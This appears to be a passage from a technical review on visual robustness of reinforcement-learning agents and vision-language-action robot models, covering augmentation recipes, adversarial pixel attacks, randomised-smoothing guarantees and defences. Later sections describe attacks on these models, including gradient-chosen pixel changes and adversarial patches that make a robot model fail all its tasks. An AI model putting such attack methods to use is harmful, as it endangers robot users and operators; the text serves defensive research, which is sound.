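Tandon and colleagues also tested a much simpler alternative called masked noise. It leaves the robot and task objects untouched and changes the rest of the image in one of five ways: static, large pixels, heavy blur, black or jittered colours. Each demonstration gets only one of these effects. In this longer training run, every recipe kept all the real demonstrations and added altered copies. RoboEngine is an earlier method that generates new backgrounds.

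| Added copies | Familiar scene | Distracting objects | Steel table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentron | 71.3% | 66.0% | 60.7% |
| RoboEngine | 57.3% | 53.3% | 41.3% |
| Masked noise | 68.7% | 52.0% | 48.0% |

Masked noise did about as well as RoboEngine when there were distracting objects and better in the other two conditions. With distracting objects, its success rate was 14 points lower than Augmentron's, mostly because of the vase trials, where it succeeded 6% of the time and Augmentron 44%. It did slightly better than Augmentron with the towel, succeeding in 88% of trials compared with 80%. Augmentron also had the advantage of more data, since it added two altered copies of each demonstration and the others added one.

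Augmentron is fast for a generative method but still needs a lot of computing. On eight H100 GPUs, it took 0.47 hours to edit 30 minutes of demonstrations from four cameras, while RoboEngine took 8.14 hours. At that rate, Augmentron would need about eight and a half hours to make one edited copy of the full training set. Filling the background with noise takes almost no computing, but it still requires knowing which pixels to protect. Noise and random convolutions applied to the whole image don't require this, but they also disturb the objects the robot has to handle.

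*REKI* provides separate evidence that basic augmentation still matters in a recent VLA model. Removing colour jitter and random cropping from the model's fine-tuning reduced success on LIBERO-Plus by 23.6 points when the camera was moved. Removing them affected success by less than five points when image quality or object layout changed. Cropping probably accounts for most of the drop with a moved camera, because it shifts objects within the image and jitter doesn't, but the experiment removed both at once.

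Simple disturbances are therefore most justified when they match a likely change, such as cropping for a moved camera or realistic noise for a faulty depth sensor. They are also useful for producing the disturbed input in a consistency loss, where VIGOR worked with either overlay or random convolution. They help less when the model already handles new colours and backgrounds, as the best VLA models do on LIBERO-Plus.

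None of these robot studies trained a VLA model separately with uniform noise, tile masking and full-strength random convolution. Masked noise comes closest, but it mixes five disturbances and protects the important objects. A useful next test would apply each of the three disturbances to the background alone and then to the whole image, with the same number of altered demonstrations. This would separate the benefit of the disturbance from the benefit of protecting the important objects.

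## Does training on random disturbances protect against an attacker?

Training on random disturbances can make an agent harder to attack, but it does not make the agent secure. An attacker here is someone who can alter the agent's observations after training and picks the most damaging alteration. Random disturbances almost never resemble that alteration, even when they change each pixel by as much. Noise can support a guarantee if the agent also adds noise to its observations whenever it acts, but the guarantee covers only small alterations, and the added noise can greatly reduce performance.

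### Random and chosen disturbances

Suppose an agent computes one number from a colour image of 64 × 64 pixels. It multiplies each of the 12,288 values by the same weight *w* and adds up the results. Uniform noise between −*e* and *e* pushes some values up and others down, so most of its effect cancels. The standard deviation of the total change is

*w* · (*e*/√3) · √12,288 = 64*we*.

An attacker with the same limit shifts every value in the same direction and moves the total by 12,288*we*, which is 192 times as far.

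For noise to match the attacker's effect in a typical draw, its range would have to be 192 times as large. If *e* is 0.01, that means ±1.92, nearly twice the full brightness scale. At the original range, even a draw five standard deviations from the average, which happens less than once in a million, has under 3% of the attacker's effect.

The attacker's advantage comes from adding up many tiny changes. For an agent that weights *n* values equally, the advantage is √(3*n*), so it would be only about 1.7 for an agent that used a single value.

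Training with noise still helps a little against an attacker. As the earlier derivation showed, it penalises steep responses to individual pixels, and flatter responses reduce the effect of every small disturbance. But halving all the weights in the example halves the effects of both the noise and the attack, so the attack's effect is still 192 times as large as the noise's.

### The attack test on random convolution

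Lee and colleagues tested whether their random convolution method also protects against attacks. They changed each pixel value by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about two and a half of the 255 brightness steps. Each change went in the direction that made the agent's preferred action less likely, which they found in a single step using the network's gradient. The agents played in their training environments, so only the attack was new to them.

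| | PPO | PPO, loss | Random convolution | Random convolution, loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, one level | 100 → 61.5 | 38.5% | 100 → 88.0 | 12.0% |
| CoinRun, 500 levels | 96.2 → 77.4 | 19.5% | 99.6 → 84.4 | 15.3% |
| DeepMind Lab maze | 352.5 → 163.5 | 53.6% | 368.0 → 184.0 | 50.0% |

The advantage is large only in the one-level game. In the maze, both agents lost about half their score. Lee and colleagues give no spread between runs for this test, so the small differences in the last two rows could be due to chance. The method also includes feature matching, so even the first row does not isolate the effect of the filters.

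### Why one attack is not enough

A high score under attack shows only that this particular attack failed, so the agent may still be vulnerable to others. The finished agent averages its decisions over ten random filters, but the formula for the attack contains no filters. If the attack ignored them, it may have changed some pixels in the wrong direction and made the agent look safer than it was.

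Sun, Gao and Weng (2024), in *Breaking the Barrier*, measured how misleading it can be to test a noise-based defence with an attack that ignores the noise. Their agents, based on Q-learning, added random noise to each observation before acting. In the Atari game *Freeway*, a standard attack lowered the score from 34.0 to 32.0, while an attack that accounted for the noise lowered it to 6.6. Across three games, the standard attack reduced the score by an average of 23.6%, and the attack that accounted for the noise reduced it by 61.8%.

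The same correction made no significant difference for their PPO agents, which controlled simulated robots, so Lee and colleagues' test may not have had this problem. But the choice of attack mattered for PPO too. On a normalised scale, a plain PPO agent scored 0.87 without an attack, 0.60 under the weakest of four attacks and 0.13 under the strongest.

Protection also depends on the strength of the attack. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that agents trained against a single attack strength could handle attacks of that strength but not much weaker or stronger ones. Choosing the strength at random during training protected agents over a wider range. Testing an agent only at strength 0.01 therefore gives little information about how it will perform at 0.005 or 0.05.

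### Guarantees from noise at decision time

Randomised smoothing makes noise a permanent part of the agent. In the version by Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, the agent adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every observation before it chooses an action. Suppose that, without an attacker, it reaches a certain score with probability *p*. Under any attack of total size *B* or less, the probability is still at least

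Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *B*/σ).

Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *z*, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. *B* is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every pixel over the whole episode. If *p* is 0.95, an attack with *B* = σ can lower the probability to 74% at worst, and one with *B* = 2σ to 36%.

The guarantee works because the noise hides the alteration. With noise added, the agent could receive any of a wide distribution of images, and the attack shifts that distribution. If the shift is small compared with the spread of the noise, the distribution is almost the same as before, so the agent's behaviour can't change much on average.

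In a game, the attacker can also watch the agent and adapt, so the usual proof for image classifiers doesn't apply. Kumar and colleagues proved that adapting doesn't weaken the guarantee, because an adaptive attacker can do no more damage than one who uses the entire budget on a single value in the first observation. The formula therefore holds for every attack within the budget, including attacks not yet invented.

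Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, also derived guarantees for single actions. The version by Sun, Gao and Weng is simpler to state. The agent makes many noisy copies of the image and lets them vote on the action. If the winner gets a share *p*₁ of the votes and the runner-up *p*₂, no alteration smaller than

(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂))

can change the winner. With σ = 0.1 and a vote of 90% to 10%, this radius is 0.128. Spread evenly over a greyscale image of 84 × 84 pixels, it amounts to less than half a brightness step per pixel.

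CROP averages the critic's values instead of counting votes, so its guarantee requires the full range those values can take. Estimating that range too narrowly exaggerates the guarantee. In an example by Sun, Gao and Weng, the same two action values give a radius of 0.086 with a narrow range and 0.007 with a wide one.

Lee and colleagues similarly average over random filters at test time, but this carries no such guarantee. In a black area, every filter outputs zero. If an attacker brightens that area slightly, almost every filter outputs a nonzero value, so the distributions of filtered images for the original and the altered image barely overlap, and the proof fails.

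### What the guarantee costs

The guaranteed budget is small compared with ordinary attacks. Changing every value of a 64 × 64 colour image by 0.01, as in the test by Lee and colleagues, has a size of 1.11 in one frame and 11.1 over 100 frames. To guarantee even a 50% chance of success when *p* is 0.95, σ would have to be about 6.7, on a scale where full brightness is 1. No agent could see anything through that much noise. An agent might still withstand the attack, but the formula could not guarantee it.

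Kumar and colleagues found that their guarantees did not scale to longer games, so their main test on *Pong* ended after the first point, typically after about 100 steps. Estimating each guarantee took 10,000 episodes. The guarantees were still useful on this short game and a pole-balancing task, because the guaranteed average score was higher than what undefended agents scored under a practical attack.

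The other drawback is lower performance when nobody attacks. Sun, Gao and Weng compared several agents on three Atari games, with scores normalised so that a plain agent gets 1. The attack size is the largest change to any pixel value.

| Agent | No attack | Attack of 0.01 | Attack of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Q-learning | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Plain, with noise added only when acting | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
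| Plain, with noise and a trained denoiser | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.38 |
| RADIAL | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.21 |
| RADIAL, with noise and a trained denoiser | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.74 |

RADIAL calculates limits on how much an attack could change an agent's action values, and trains the agent against those limits. The denoiser is an extra network, placed before the agent, that learns to remove the noise while keeping the action values accurate. Its training targets come from clean images, as in the more stable augmentation methods for Q-learning.

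Adding noise to an unprepared agent cut its score by more than half and gave it no protection. Preparing the agent for the noise almost eliminated this loss. The third row is the best evidence that random noise can protect against an attacker, because that agent never trained on an attack and still kept 82% of the plain agent's normal score under the weaker one. The protection came from using the denoiser together with noise both in training and when acting, and most of it disappeared under the stronger attack.

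Training with Gaussian noise alone did much worse in the tests by Wu and colleagues. On *Freeway*, agents trained this way had small guaranteed radii, and adding more noise at decision time barely enlarged them. Agents trained with RADIAL had the largest radii at every noise level. The right amount of noise also depends on the game. *Freeway* agents tolerated a σ of up to 1, while 0.01 to 0.03 suited most agents in *Pong*. More noise makes the critic's values change more gradually, but it also narrows the gap between the values of the best two actions, and the radius depends on that gap.

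*CAMP in the Odyssey* (Wang, Moore and colleagues, 2025) uses a loss that directly widens the gap between the values of the best two actions on noisy observations. A second network, trained in the usual way, keeps the agent's choices sensible. For the same size of attack, the guaranteed return was up to twice that of agents trained on Gaussian noise, but it still falls quickly as the permitted attack grows.

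### Can defending against attacks make natural changes worse?

Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, argues that it can. Korkmaz compared plain Q-learning agents with agents trained by RADIAL and SA-DDQN, both of which train against worst-case pixel changes. One test brightened every pixel by between 3 and 20 steps, apparently on the usual scale of 255. The attack-trained agent failed completely, while the plain agent's performance barely changed.

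Korkmaz's explanation is that attacks mainly add fine detail to an image, so training against them protects only against fine-grained changes. Changing the brightness, by contrast, affects the whole image evenly. A limit on the size of each pixel change doesn't capture this difference. A slight brightening that a person barely notices can change every pixel by more than the limit used in training.

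Other results in the same paper are mixed. The next table shows the share of the score each agent lost under fixed changes, where 1 means the score fell to the game's minimum.

| | SA-DDQN | RADIAL | Plain |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BankHeist*, brightness and contrast | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| *BankHeist*, blur | 0.003 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| *Pong*, brightness and contrast | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| *Pong*, blur | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

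In this table, the attack-trained agents did about as well as the plain one or better, and blur barely affected SA-DDQN in *BankHeist*. But Korkmaz used settings that had already ruined the plain agents' performance in an earlier experiment, so the table was unlikely to show the plain agents ahead. The brightness test is more informative because it varied the strength of the change. It shows that defending against attacks can make an agent more fragile in other ways, but not that it always does.

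Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence in *RobustVLA* that the two goals are compatible. They trained VLA models against the most harmful small errors in the robot's actions, and also required the same action for clean and disturbed inputs. A bandit algorithm like the one in UCB-DrAC chose the disturbances, but it tried to pick the most harmful one instead of the most helpful. Average success under 17 kinds of disturbance, such as blur, dead pixels, new lighting and external forces, rose by 12.6 points for π0 and 10.4 for OpenVLA. This is not a direct reply to Korkmaz, because the worst-case training applied to actions and the test used ordinary image disturbances.

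### Attacks on robot models

VLA models have the same weakness. *When Alignment Fails* (2025) reports that one such model failed 48% of its tasks under Gaussian noise, and 100% when a small patch with a pattern designed to mislead the model appeared on the robot's arm. The two disturbances were not matched in strength, so the figures don't measure how much the attacker gains by choosing the pattern. Salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, caused 85% of tasks to fail, so a model that copes with one kind of random noise may not cope with another.

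Defences partly protect physical robots. In *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models against attacks on some tasks, then transferred the resulting weight changes to models for other tasks. With printed patches in view, average success on a physical robot rose from 20.3% to 45.8%, but the defence did not cover every type of attack.

Another option is to detect the attack instead of training the model to ignore it. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) checks whether the robot's position in the image agrees with its joint sensors. Patches disrupted the estimate of the robot's position, while ordinary changes in lighting and background did not. A check like this could avoid the trade-off that Korkmaz describes, since the model doesn't have to become less sensitive to its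 images.

Smoothing may also become practical for these models. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) extend the guarantee to models that generate text by sorting their answers into a fixed set of actions, such as robot commands. They also show that 100 to 1,000 times fewer noisy samples are enough, with little loss. But the guarantee would still hold only for alterations up to a certain size. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) demonstrates attacks that are not bound by such limits and change what the image shows while keeping it realistic.
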